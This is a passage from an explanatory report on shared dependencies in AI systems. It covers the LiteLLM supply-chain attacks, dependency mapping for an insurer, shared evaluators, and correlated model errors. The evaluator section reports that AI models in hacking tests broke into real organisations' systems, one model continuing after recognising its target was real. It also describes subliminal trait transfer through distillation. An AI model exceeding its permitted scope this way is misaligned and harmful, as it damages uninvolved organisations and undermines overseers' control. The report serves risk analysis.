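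The download counts also differ, mostly for the same reason. FutureSearch found 46,996 downloads of the two versions in PyPI's public download logs for its 46-minute window, while PyPI reports more than 119,000 over the whole attack. The rates are roughly 1,000 and 800 downloads a minute, so the counts are compatible if the attack lasted as long as PyPI's report indicates. PyPI runs the registry and carried out the quarantine, which is a reason to prefer its figure. The longest window is the safest for checking exposure, and LiteLLM told users to check anything they had installed up to 16:00 UTC.

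PyPI also used its count to estimate how many users accept new versions automatically. LiteLLM normally gets around 1,700 installs a minute, so 800 a minute suggests that 40% to 50% of installs took whatever version was newest.

None of these figures counts victims. A company's build system may install the same package hundreds of times a day, while a single download to an internal mirror may supply hundreds of machines.

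The estimate of organisations came in August from CloudSEK, a threat intelligence company, which worked from a dataset of leaked credentials. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports CloudSEK's figures as 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines. CPO Magazine reports that some of the credentials had no email address, custom domain or server name to connect them with an organisation, which suggests that CloudSEK used such details to match the others. CloudSEK calls the result "reconstructed exposure" and warns that it doesn't prove that every listed organisation was compromised.

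The headline of the SC Media article omits that warning. The pipeline figure is more than three times PyPI's count of downloads. Internal mirrors could explain some of the difference, but it seems more likely that the figure includes pipelines that stolen credentials could have reached, even if those pipelines never installed LiteLLM. The number of organisations could be too low or too high, because it leaves out credentials that nobody could attribute and includes organisations whose stolen credentials may never have been used.

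There is better evidence that the effects lasted. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that a second company, Hudson Rock, examined the stolen material and supported CloudSEK's findings. An independent researcher, Kevin Beaumont, found that some of the keys still worked nearly five months after the attack, although the affected organisation insisted that it had replaced them. The link was open for a few hours at most, but the consequences lasted for months because replacing every exposed key took far longer than removing the bad release.

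### October 2026: a key that nobody revoked

After March, LiteLLM replaced its credentials, pinned its build tools and began to separate the build steps. The second compromise came through a route these changes did not cover.

According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), written with LiteLLM's director of security, someone at the company published a configuration file on 27 May that contained the master key to an internal tool for running coding agents. Colleagues quickly noticed, removed the file from view and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key.

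An attacker used it on 10 October. The tool was experimental and had nothing to do with publishing releases, but it held an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, the service where the company keeps its code. The token gave the attacker control of every repository, including the one that publishes releases. On 21 October LiteLLM's release pipeline published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

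LiteLLM normally required approval for each release from a special account tied to a device in its office. That week the company had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release, and by then the attacker held two engineers' tokens. Wang adds that the owner's access would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway. Both approvals depended on the security of one account, so they were not independent checks.

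The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM had it frozen on PyPI by 13:23 and removed the Docker images by 14:20. The images took longer because the company had to wake the people with access to them. This time the official Docker image did not protect users, because the compromised pipeline had produced it. Customers of the private enterprise release were unaffected, according to *Contained* (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026).

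Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads but does not explain how Wiz arrived at it. If the method was similar to PyPI's, downloads ran at a little under 500 a minute, slower than in March. More users may have started pinning their versions, but the two counts are too uncertain to show whether they did. Martin does not estimate how many organisations were affected, and none had publicly confirmed a breach when the article appeared on 26 October.

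Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service to find out which AI models the accounts could use. An analyst mapping a gateway should therefore draw an arrow from it to every account whose keys it can read.

### Which sources would have shown the links

The two compromises involved three links that a user of LiteLLM would have wanted to know about beforehand. The user's application depended on LiteLLM, LiteLLM's build depended on Trivy, and LiteLLM's releases depended on a key to an unrelated tool.

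| Source | Application → LiteLLM | LiteLLM's build → Trivy | LiteLLM's releases → exposed key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bill of materials | Yes, if it covers indirect dependencies | No, the scanner is not part of the product | No |
| G7 elements for AI | Yes | Doubtful, since the infrastructure cluster may not extend to a supplier's build tools | No |
| The user's network traffic | Partly, through downloads from PyPI | No | No |
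| Contracts and DORA registers | Only for paying customers | Unlikely | No |
| Securities filings and public maps | Unlikely | No | No |
| LiteLLM's build scripts | No | Yes | No |
| LiteLLM's own list of keys and what they open | No | Partly, by showing which build steps could read release keys | Yes |

The first link is easy to find with bills of materials. A company with a current bill for each application could have searched them for the malicious versions within minutes of the news. However, a bill lists only what went into a past build. If the build accepts the newest version of LiteLLM, it could install a malicious release today that isn't in yesterday's bill. The analyst should therefore also record on the link which versions the build accepts.

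Trivy is a harder case because a bill of materials could have misled LiteLLM users. CISA says that recipients of a bill should be able to conclude that a vulnerability doesn't affect them if the bill doesn't list the vulnerable component. That is reasonable for a flaw in code that ships with the product, but Trivy doesn't ship with LiteLLM. When news of the Trivy compromise broke, a user who followed this advice would have searched the bill for Trivy, found nothing and concluded that they were unaffected.

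The link was visible in LiteLLM's build script, and the code is public. But an ordinary application may include hundreds of libraries, each with its own build, and users can't realistically read every script. It makes more sense to read the scripts of the few libraries that handle keys or that several systems depend on.

No user could have found the October link, but LiteLLM could have. Its staff already knew the most important part, because they had listed the key for revocation. They may not have had a record of what the key gave access to. Revoking a key seems less urgent if it is described as the key to an experimental tool than if it is described as the key to a tool that can change every release. Even so, the main failure was that nobody finished a task the company had already identified, and a better map wouldn't necessarily have changed that.

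### Mapping the insurer

The insurer's analyst starts with the three systems and the customer agent's fallback. The systems need providers A and B and the gateway library to run. Updating the systems requires the package registry that supplies the gateway and the two engineers who hold the deployment keys.

The same gateway appears under three names. The claims team's bill of materials lists it under its package name, the fraud team has given its copy an internal name, and it appears in the customer agent's documents only as a "model router". The package identifiers match, so the analyst merges the three entries into one node. The analyst keeps the version numbers on the links because a bad release would affect only the systems that install it, while a flaw that has been in the code for years would affect all three.

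Next the analyst asks A and B where they run the insurer's models. Both reply that they use secure facilities in the EU and don't disclose addresses. The analyst adds an unknown site under each provider, then marks every node that each system reaches.

| Node | Claims triage | Fraud checker | Customer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A | Yes | | Yes |
| Provider B | | Yes | As fallback |
| Gateway library | Yes | Yes | Yes |
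| Package registry | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two engineers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A's data centre (unknown) | Yes | | Yes |
| B's data centre (unknown) | | Yes | As fallback |

The map now shows that all three systems reach the gateway. The record of what passes along its links also shows that the gateway holds the keys to both providers' accounts, which increases the risk. A compromise like LiteLLM's could expose all three systems and those accounts at once.

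The last two rows should be a single row with a mark in every column, because A and B rent space in the same building. A fire there would stop all three systems, and the fallback would fail along with the provider it was meant to replace. As drawn, the map makes it look as if the customer agent would survive the loss of either site.

The insurer can't correct the mistake from any of its sources. Its bills of materials list only software, and its traffic goes to the providers' public addresses. Finding the same country listed for both providers in its DORA register would be a weak clue. Finding the same data-centre company listed under both would be a stronger clue, but such companies often run many buildings.

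A provider that refuses to give the analyst its site's address might still say whether it shares a building with a named competitor, or might give the address in confidence to an auditor who compares the two and reports only whether they match. It also helps to find out whether each provider is withholding the answer or doesn't know it, perhaps because a cloud company chooses the site. The insurer can make the answer a condition of renewal if the provider is withholding it, but if the provider doesn't know, the analyst has to ask the cloud company. Until an answer arrives, the analyst should join the two unknown sites with a dotted line marked "possibly the same", so that nobody reads two blank entries as evidence of two buildings.

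## Mapping shared people, contractors and evaluators

The insurer's map has one row for its two engineers, but losing a password, approving a bad change and resigning would each cause the insurer a different problem. The analyst should therefore list each person's access, judgement and working hours separately, and note who else could supply them. A bill of materials doesn't list people, so the analyst has to get this evidence from other records.

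| Shared person | Where to find the link | What those records miss |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator of several systems | Account lists, key inventories, login records | Passwords that colleagues share informally |
| Reviewer who approves several systems | Approval records in the code repository | How carefully the reviewer read each change |
| Contractor or tester who also serves rivals | Contracts, and the contractor's own publicity | Confidential clients, and freelancers the contractor hires |
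| Maintainer of a library | The package registry's publishing accounts, and the history of changes | Whether the maintainer is about to give up |
| Colleague who moves between projects | Staff lists and design documents | Assumptions that nobody wrote down |

### People inside one organisation

The map needs to show what administrators could do, and login records show only what they have done. An engineer who opened the fraud checker twice last year may still be able to replace it tonight. The map also needs to include indirect powers. If two engineers can reset each other's passwords, a thief who takes over one account can soon use both, and a rule that requires two approvals gives little protection, as at LiteLLM in October.

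Approval records give a name and a time for each release. The analyst can sort them by reviewer and look for anyone who approves several systems, especially within a few minutes of each other.

Shared assumptions are the hardest link to find. Suppose an engineer believes that an empty reply from a model means "nothing suspicious", when it actually means that the request failed. The engineer builds this assumption into the claims triage system, then moves to the fraud checker and does the same there. The two systems now have the same fault, even though they share no code. One way to look for such faults is to have each team separately write down what its system does with an empty, late or garbled reply. If the answers match, someone should still check them against the provider's documentation, since both teams may have learned the same mistake from one person.

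Privacy limits how much of this an employer should collect. An access log also records when and where someone worked, and European data protection law requires employers to have a specific purpose and to gather no more than they need. For the map, an entry such as "Engineer 1 can release triage and the fraud checker" is enough, without a name or login history.

Mapping between companies is less complete than mapping within one. The insurer can't ask for provider A's staff list, so it can't discover that the freelancer who configures A's safety filter does the same job for B. But it can ask each provider which outside firms test or have access to its models, and whether those firms also work for the other provider.

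### The chance of a second mistake

Once the map shows one engineer approving two systems, the insurer will want to know how often that engineer would get both wrong. Nuclear engineers have a method for this, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for the American nuclear regulator. It has five levels of dependence between two human actions. N is the chance that a person makes the second error when nothing links it to the first.

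Suppose changes to triage and the fraud checker each contain a serious fault, and the engineer misses such a fault 1% of the time (N = 0.01).

| Dependence | Chance of missing the second fault after missing the first | With N = 0.01 | Chance of missing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | About 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | About 15% | 1 in 660 |
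| High | (1 + N)/2 | About 50% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

The three middle formulas have the form d + (1 − d)N, where d is 1/20, 1/7 or 1/2. One can read d as the chance that the first mistake is repeated. Otherwise the person starts afresh and errs at the usual rate, N.

Approving both changes ten minutes apart with the same checklist looks like high dependence, so the engineer would miss both faults about fifty times as often as two independent reviewers would. High dependence also reduces the benefit of training. If training halved N, two independent reviewers would both fail a quarter as often as before, but the engineer would miss both faults about half as often.

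The choice of level makes a large difference and depends on judgement. In *Dynamic Approach to Dependency Analysis in Human Reliability Analysis*, Ahn, Heo and colleagues list subjective expert evaluation among the problems with methods derived from THERP. In a newer method from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, analysts no longer use the five levels. They check whether two actions share a function or system, people, a location or a procedure, and whether they happen close together in time. These questions work well for the insurer even without the formulas. If the other engineer gave the second approval the next day, the people and times would be different, but both engineers would still be using the same checklist.

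The percentages may not carry over from nuclear plants. Swain and Guttmann relied heavily on judgement in choosing them, and more than forty years later Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, were still working on the empirical basis for the numbers. The setting also differs, since control-room operators follow written procedures and may have minutes to respond to an emergency, while an engineer approving software has automated tests and can leave the decision until the next day. If the two changes are identical copies, the second review is hardly a new attempt, and complete dependence may be the better assumption.

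Code reviewers probably also miss far more than 1% of serious faults. If the engineer misses 30%, two independent reviews would both fail 9% of the time, and two highly dependent reviews would both fail 19.5% of the time. Dependence therefore roughly doubles the risk at a 30% miss rate but multiplies it by fifty at 1%, so it matters most where each person is very reliable.

A mistake can also make the next one less likely. For example, an engineer who discovers the fault in triage may read the fraud checker's change with unusual care. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) includes this possibility in its wider treatment of dependence, but THERP's formulas can't represent it because they never give a result below N.

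The insurer could get better figures by planting harmless faults in pairs of test changes and counting how often a reviewer who misses one also misses the other. Until then, the formulas are useful mainly as a warning against multiplying 1% by 1%, which would treat the two misses as independent.

### Projects with one or two maintainers

Many of the people an AI system depends on have never heard of its owner. A software library used by thousands of companies may have only one volunteer who understands it. Researchers measure this dependence with the *truck factor*, the smallest number of developers whose departure would leave a project in serious trouble.

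Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016) estimated the truck factor of 133 popular GitHub projects in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*. They worked out who had written each file from the change history, then removed the most important authors one at a time until more than half of the files had no author left. In 65% of the projects, this took only one or two removals. When they asked developers about the results, 53% of the usable answers agreed at least partly with the estimate. The sample is now a decade old and contains only popular projects, so it may not describe the libraries in a present-day AI system.

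The truck factor also measures knowledge of the code, not control over releases. A project with twenty active authors may have only one person who can publish a new version. That person's account is the more urgent concern if the threat is account theft or an impostor who patiently wins a maintainer's trust, as happened with the compression tool XZ Utils.

One maintainer can also connect libraries that have no code in common. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues, 2019) found that installing an average package from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, meant trusting 39 maintainers. It also calculated that a very small number of accounts would be enough to insert malicious code into most packages on the registry. An analyst can look for shared maintainers by listing the publishing accounts behind every library in the bills of materials and searching for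 repeats, as with suppliers.

### Labelling firms that serve rival developers

Data-labelling firms recruit people to write example answers, rank models' replies and mark mistakes, and developers train their models on the results. A firm that works for several developers sees each one's instructions, which can reveal what that developer is trying to teach its next model. The same worker may rank replies for two rival developers in one week.

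In June 2025 Meta invested about $14.3 billion in Scale AI, one of the largest data-labelling firms, for a 49% stake, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to cut ties, and OpenAI was also winding down its work with the firm. Scale's other customers now shared a contractor that was part-owned by a competitor, which changed their risk even though there had been no outage or theft.

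An analyst should therefore record who owns a contractor as well as whom it serves, and check again after any large investment in it. The registers that European financial firms keep might not have caught this change, because they record a supplier's ultimate parent company, and a minority investor usually isn't one. Customers who leave a contractor together may also move to the same remaining supplier, since there are few, and so form a new shared dependency.

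### One testing firm and four developers

Evaluators are in a similar position to labelling firms, except that developers and their customers also rely on them to find problems. Irregular, a security firm with offices in Israel and the United States, tests models for several leading developers before release. In 2026 a fault in its test environments affected models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google.

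The tests were hacking exercises against fictional companies. Internet access was on in Irregular's environments when it should have been off, and in one exercise the fictional company had the same name as a real one. In a small share of runs, models broke into the systems of real organisations.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI (2026) treats that incident as separate from the ones at Irregular. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents across six runs. Four of those runs affected the same organisation. Anthropic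 told Irregular on 27 July.

| Developer | How it learned | Public statement | Real organisations affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own review, 23–24 July | 30 July | Three, the earliest in April |
| OpenAI | From Irregular, 29 July | 4 August | One website |
| Meta | From Irregular, in late July | 5 August | One |
| Google | From Irregular, in late July | 18 September | Three, in May |

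The statements span just over seven weeks. The last column adds up to eight organisations, but that total probably counts at least one victim more than once. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that different models targeted the same real domain. Irregular gave no total of its own.

The companies describe the cause slightly differently. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta attributes it to a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic refers to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and accepts that either could have checked the connections beforehand or read the logs more closely. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), a source says that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so their expectations could differ. These accounts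 are compatible. A setting was wrong, and the division of work between customer and supplier made it easy for each to assume that the other had checked.

Irregular also argues that the public disclosures all concern one underlying issue from a single evaluation scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objects in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that sharing a root cause doesn't make them a single incident. He is right, and the claim about a single scenario is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents arose in a different scenario. The open internet connection is the common cause, while the unlucky name explains only some of the cases. Irregular could protect all of its customers by fixing one setting, but each organisation that a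 model broke into still had its own damage to repair.

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, draws the main lesson, which is about managing a supplier because the incidents shared one misconfigured environment. If four developers had independently lost control of their models, the lesson would have been about what the models can do. This is mostly correct, but although the supplier's mistake gave every model the same opportunity, the harm depended partly on which model had it. According to Anthropic, the oldest of its three models carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped.

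The developers' monitoring did not make up for the supplier's mistake. About three months passed between the earliest incidents and Anthropic's review. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was taken aback by how long the developers took to notice (*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026).

### What outsiders could have mapped

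The four developers' shared link to Irregular was public, and an analyst could have mapped it in an hour by drawing one node for Irregular and an arrow to it from each developer. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, which announced $80 million in funding, named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK government among those it had worked with. Its *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, about an earlier version of the model involved in the incident, announced its work with Meta.

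The analyst couldn't have seen the faulty setting, and even the list of affected developers stayed incomplete for weeks. Irregular says it told the relevant developers in late July. It published its account in August and wrote that it had waited until all relevant customers had commented publicly, so readers had good reason to believe that only three developers were involved. Google didn't confirm its incidents until a month later. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google felt the incidents did not require public disclosure.

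Questions also tended to go to the customer instead of the supplier. In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta's chief executive to explain how Irregular's test environment was isolated and what had gone wrong with it. Irregular was better placed to answer, and its answer would have covered the other developers too.

A second shared evaluator, the UK's AI Security Institute, found 19 events in the same weeks in which models went beyond the permitted scope of its tests. It had deliberately enabled internet access for those tests. OpenAI reports that two of the events involved its model and the rest involved another developer's. In one of the two, OpenAI's model used a credential that the other developer's agent had left exposed. This directly linked two rivals' systems in a way that neither rival's list of suppliers would have shown.

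### Evaluators with more access

Developers are now giving some evaluators much deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's reason is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some details would help attackers, and some, such as information about computing and training, are commercially sensitive. An evaluator can study the evidence in private and publish its conclusions.

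An evaluator with similar access to two developers could get around part of the secrecy problem. It could notice that both rely on the same contractor or building, even if it could reveal only that they overlap. The terms of access determine whether it may reveal the overlap. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), or to redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expected different terms in future.

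Greater access also makes the evaluator a more attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) reported that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and in May attackers probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information and called both incidents near-misses. An organisation that holds confidential material from several developers needs security strong enough to protect the most valuable of it, and a non-profit may find that hard to afford.

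### The case for sharing an evaluator

Developers have good reasons to use the same testers. Few people understand both advanced AI and offensive security, and a firm that works for several developers can apply what it learns from one model to the next. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* attributes trust in the firm's work to this combined expertise, though a company's description of its own strengths is weak evidence. Shared tests also make results comparable. If two developers write their own hacking exercises, scores of 60% on one and 70% on the other are little help in judging which model is more dangerous.

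Sharing a tester could even help detect rare faults. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. If the rate were 1 in 10,000 and four developers each had 5,000 runs, any one developer would have a 39% chance of finding at least one incident in its own logs, while a tester with all 20,000 runs would have an 86% chance. But the benefit depends on someone reading the logs, and here a customer found the problem before the firm that had everyone's runs.

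When a shared evaluator fixes a security problem, the fix also affects all its customers at once. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. This affects the quality of testing for every customer, because Irregular considers controlled internet access necessary for some realistic exercises.

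The argument from comparability is stronger for choosing between models than for deciding whether any of them is safe. If a shared test overlooks some kind of attack, the ranking may still be right while every model is more dangerous than its score indicates. Two firms could also run the same tests in separate environments and still produce comparable results, and a wrong setting at one would not affect the other's customers.

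The insurer's analyst should ask providers A and B which firm tests their models and whether it also runs the test environment. If both name the same firm, the analyst should add it to the map as a separate node, and the insurer should not treat two clean reports from it as independent evidence that the fallback is safe.

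## Shared training data and models that make the same mistakes

The insurer's three systems could have different vendors, buildings, engineers and testers and still make the same mistakes because they share data. Two systems may read from the same source while they run, or their models may have learned from the same material long before the insurer bought them. The insurer can disconnect a system from a shared live source, but it can't undo what a model learned in training.

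### Live data that several systems read

Suppose the insurer keeps a search index of its policy documents. An *embedding model* turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and the index returns the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Claims triage and the customer agent both use the index to look up what a policy covers. An employee mistakenly replaces the current flood policy with last year's. Triage then marks valid flood claims as suspicious, and the customer agent tells the same policyholders that they aren't covered, so the two systems appear to confirm each other.

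A change to the embedding model can do as much damage. If the data team installs a new version without reprocessing the existing documents, the vectors for new questions are no longer comparable with the stored vectors for old passages. Every system that uses the index then gets irrelevant passages, but no program crashes and nobody gets an alert.

The data team could warn the other teams if it knew who they were. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) lists "undeclared consumers" among the risks of machine learning at Google. These are systems that use another system's output without the knowledge of that system's owners. For example, the fraud team might have connected its checker to the index for a trial and never disconnected it. The data team would have no record of the checker, and the fraud team wouldn't have the index on its list of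 suppliers because nobody bought it.

Access logs are the best way to find undeclared consumers, as long as each system has its own key. If all the systems connect through one account, the log shows only that account. The analyst should also look for copies, such as a nightly export, because a program that reads a copy doesn't appear in the index's access log.

Sculley and colleagues also list hidden feedback loops. If the fraud team trains its checker on claims that triage marked as routine, the checker learns triage's mistakes as if they were correct answers. Disconnecting the two systems later would not remove these shared mistakes.

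### Common ancestry

Models from different vendors can have a common ancestry. Their developers may have trained them on the same web text or adapted them from the same base model. One developer may have used *distillation*, which means training a student model on a teacher model's outputs, or two developers may have bought the same synthetic (model-written) training data.

Kim and colleagues measured how much more often related models make the same mistakes, using 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% for random picks. After allowing for accuracy and other features, sharing a base architecture added 7.6 percentage points to this agreement, and coming from the same company added 6.6. But a typical pair with neither in common still agreed about 40% of the time, so these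 relationships don't explain most of the agreement above chance.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, suggests training on the same web text as one explanation for models' shared forecasting errors, along with similar training from human feedback and similar architectures. Human forecasters' errors before ChatGPT already had much the same pattern across topics as the models' errors, which is consistent with models having learned people's biases from their writing. However, the comparison covers only five topics, and no experiment has separated these explanations.

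### Subliminal learning

Distillation can also pass on traits that are invisible in the training data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, in work that *Nature* published in 2026, and called it *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
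2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers.
3. They train a student model on the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student had the same base model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher produces. A student with the same internals can predict those numbers better by learning the same shift, which also makes it favour cats. In a model with different internals, the numbers don't correspond to that shift.

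Abilities can pass between models in a similar way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that was good at counting letters answered general instructions, and a student model with the same base was trained on the answers. In the stronger of two set-ups, the student's letter-counting accuracy rose by 32.5 percentage points to 59.8%. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, no better than before.

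More recent experiments weaken the condition about base models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many student models on number lists and compared them with controls whose teachers had no favourite animal.

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
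| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer here means the rise in the probability that the student names the teacher's animal. It was far stronger when the student and teacher shared a base model, but it also occurred when they did not. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities for each next word instead of its finished text, pairs with the same base model had no consistent advantage. A company that distils its own model can use those probabilities, while a rival that buys answers through an online service may see only text.

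It is unclear how much of this applies to commercial models. Tang and colleagues worked mainly with very small ones. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they updated all of a student's weights instead of training a small add-on, and that it usually faded when they changed the standing instructions between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while updating all the weights of a small model, so the add-on isn't essential. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that every teacher in the preference experiments liked the animal in question, so the students may have picked up the idea of the animal rather than a liking for it.

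These experiments show that filtering the training data is not guaranteed to prevent subliminal learning, though none shows that two products on the market share a dangerous flaw because of it. If provider B says it trained on another model's outputs but removed everything objectionable, the insurer's analyst should still record the teacher and the base model on the map.

### Measuring shared mistakes

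Ancestry is often secret, but the models' answers can be compared instead. Suppose the insurer has A's and B's models sort the same 100 past claims into four categories. Each model gets 10 wrong. They are both wrong on 5 claims, and on 4 of those they choose the same wrong category.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | 4/5 | 80%, against 33% for random picks | How often both are wrong |
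| Correlation of errors | (0.05 − 0.10 × 0.10)/(0.10 × 0.90) | 0.44 | Whether the wrong answers match |
| Chance-adjusted similarity | (0.89 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813) | 0.41 | Whether the extra agreement is on right or wrong answers |

To measure the correlation between two models' errors, the analyst scores each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is correct. Each model's scores form its *error vector*, and the analyst computes the ordinary correlation between the two vectors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same questions.

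Chance-adjusted similarity starts with how often the models give the same answer, right or wrong, which here is on 89 of 100 claims. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree on about 81.3% of claims, mostly because both would be right. The measure therefore divides the agreement above that level (7.7 percentage points) by the maximum possible (18.7 points). In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a fuller version that uses the probability each model gives to every option.

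The right measure depends on how the insurer uses the models. If B checks A by assessing each claim itself and flagging disagreements, it will miss the 4 claims on which both make the same mistake. Goel and colleagues found a related problem when models graded free-text answers without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the effect remained after controlling for those models' accuracy.

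### How many opinions a panel is worth

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were known. The error in each forecast was the stated probability minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, depending on the pair. The outcomes might have been in some models' training data, so Spiro also calculated the correlations without the 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

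These correlations probably overstate what the models have in common. Every model's error is measured against the same outcome, so a surprising event pushes all the errors in the same direction. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors even if they had nothing else in common. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from other research. A better comparison would use people answering the same 568 questions.

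*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions with one true and one false answer. The average error correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. The questions came from a benchmark about common misconceptions, which may have raised both figures.

A formula converts such correlations into an effective number of independent judges. If N judges have independent errors with variance v, the variance of their average is v/N. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is v(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. Setting this equal to v/N_eff gives the number of independent judges who would do equally well:

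N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten agents with ρ = 0.68, this is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.68) = 10/7.12, or about 1.4.

| Correlation ρ | Two judges | Ten judges | Limit as judges are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.68 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The limit is 1/ρ, so enlarging the panel soon stops helping. Begin and colleagues ran betting markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies of one model, and accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%. One copy on its own scored 70.2%.

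Using models from several vendors reduces shared mistakes less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

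The formula assumes that all pairs have similar correlations, and it describes averages, so it is only a rough guide to majority votes. It also doesn't give the chance that a backup fails along with the system it replaces.

Begin and colleagues also studied one cause of correlation experimentally, comparing versions of the same model before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that people or other models have rated highly. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The increase may only mean that training made each model more consistent with itself, so it doesn't show that preference training makes different companies' models more alike.

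A buyer can measure how different models are instead of relying on the number of vendors, which is a poor guide to independence. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models from 20 providers by compressing their replies to everyday prompts. If two models' replies share patterns, a compression program can store them together in less space. Groups of five models chosen for diversity on this measure gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. The gain is modest, and the insurer would probably learn more by testing A's and B's models on its own claims.

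### The objection about baselines

All these measures compare the models with an assumption about how independent models would behave. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of this baseline can determine the result. Their criticism applies to the work of Kim and colleagues, which Garg co-wrote.

Suppose half of the insurer's claims are easy and half are hard. Each model gets every easy claim right and 40% of hard claims wrong. Among the hard claims, the two models make mistakes independently.

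| | Easy claims | Hard claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| A wrong | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| B wrong | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 80 | 80 |

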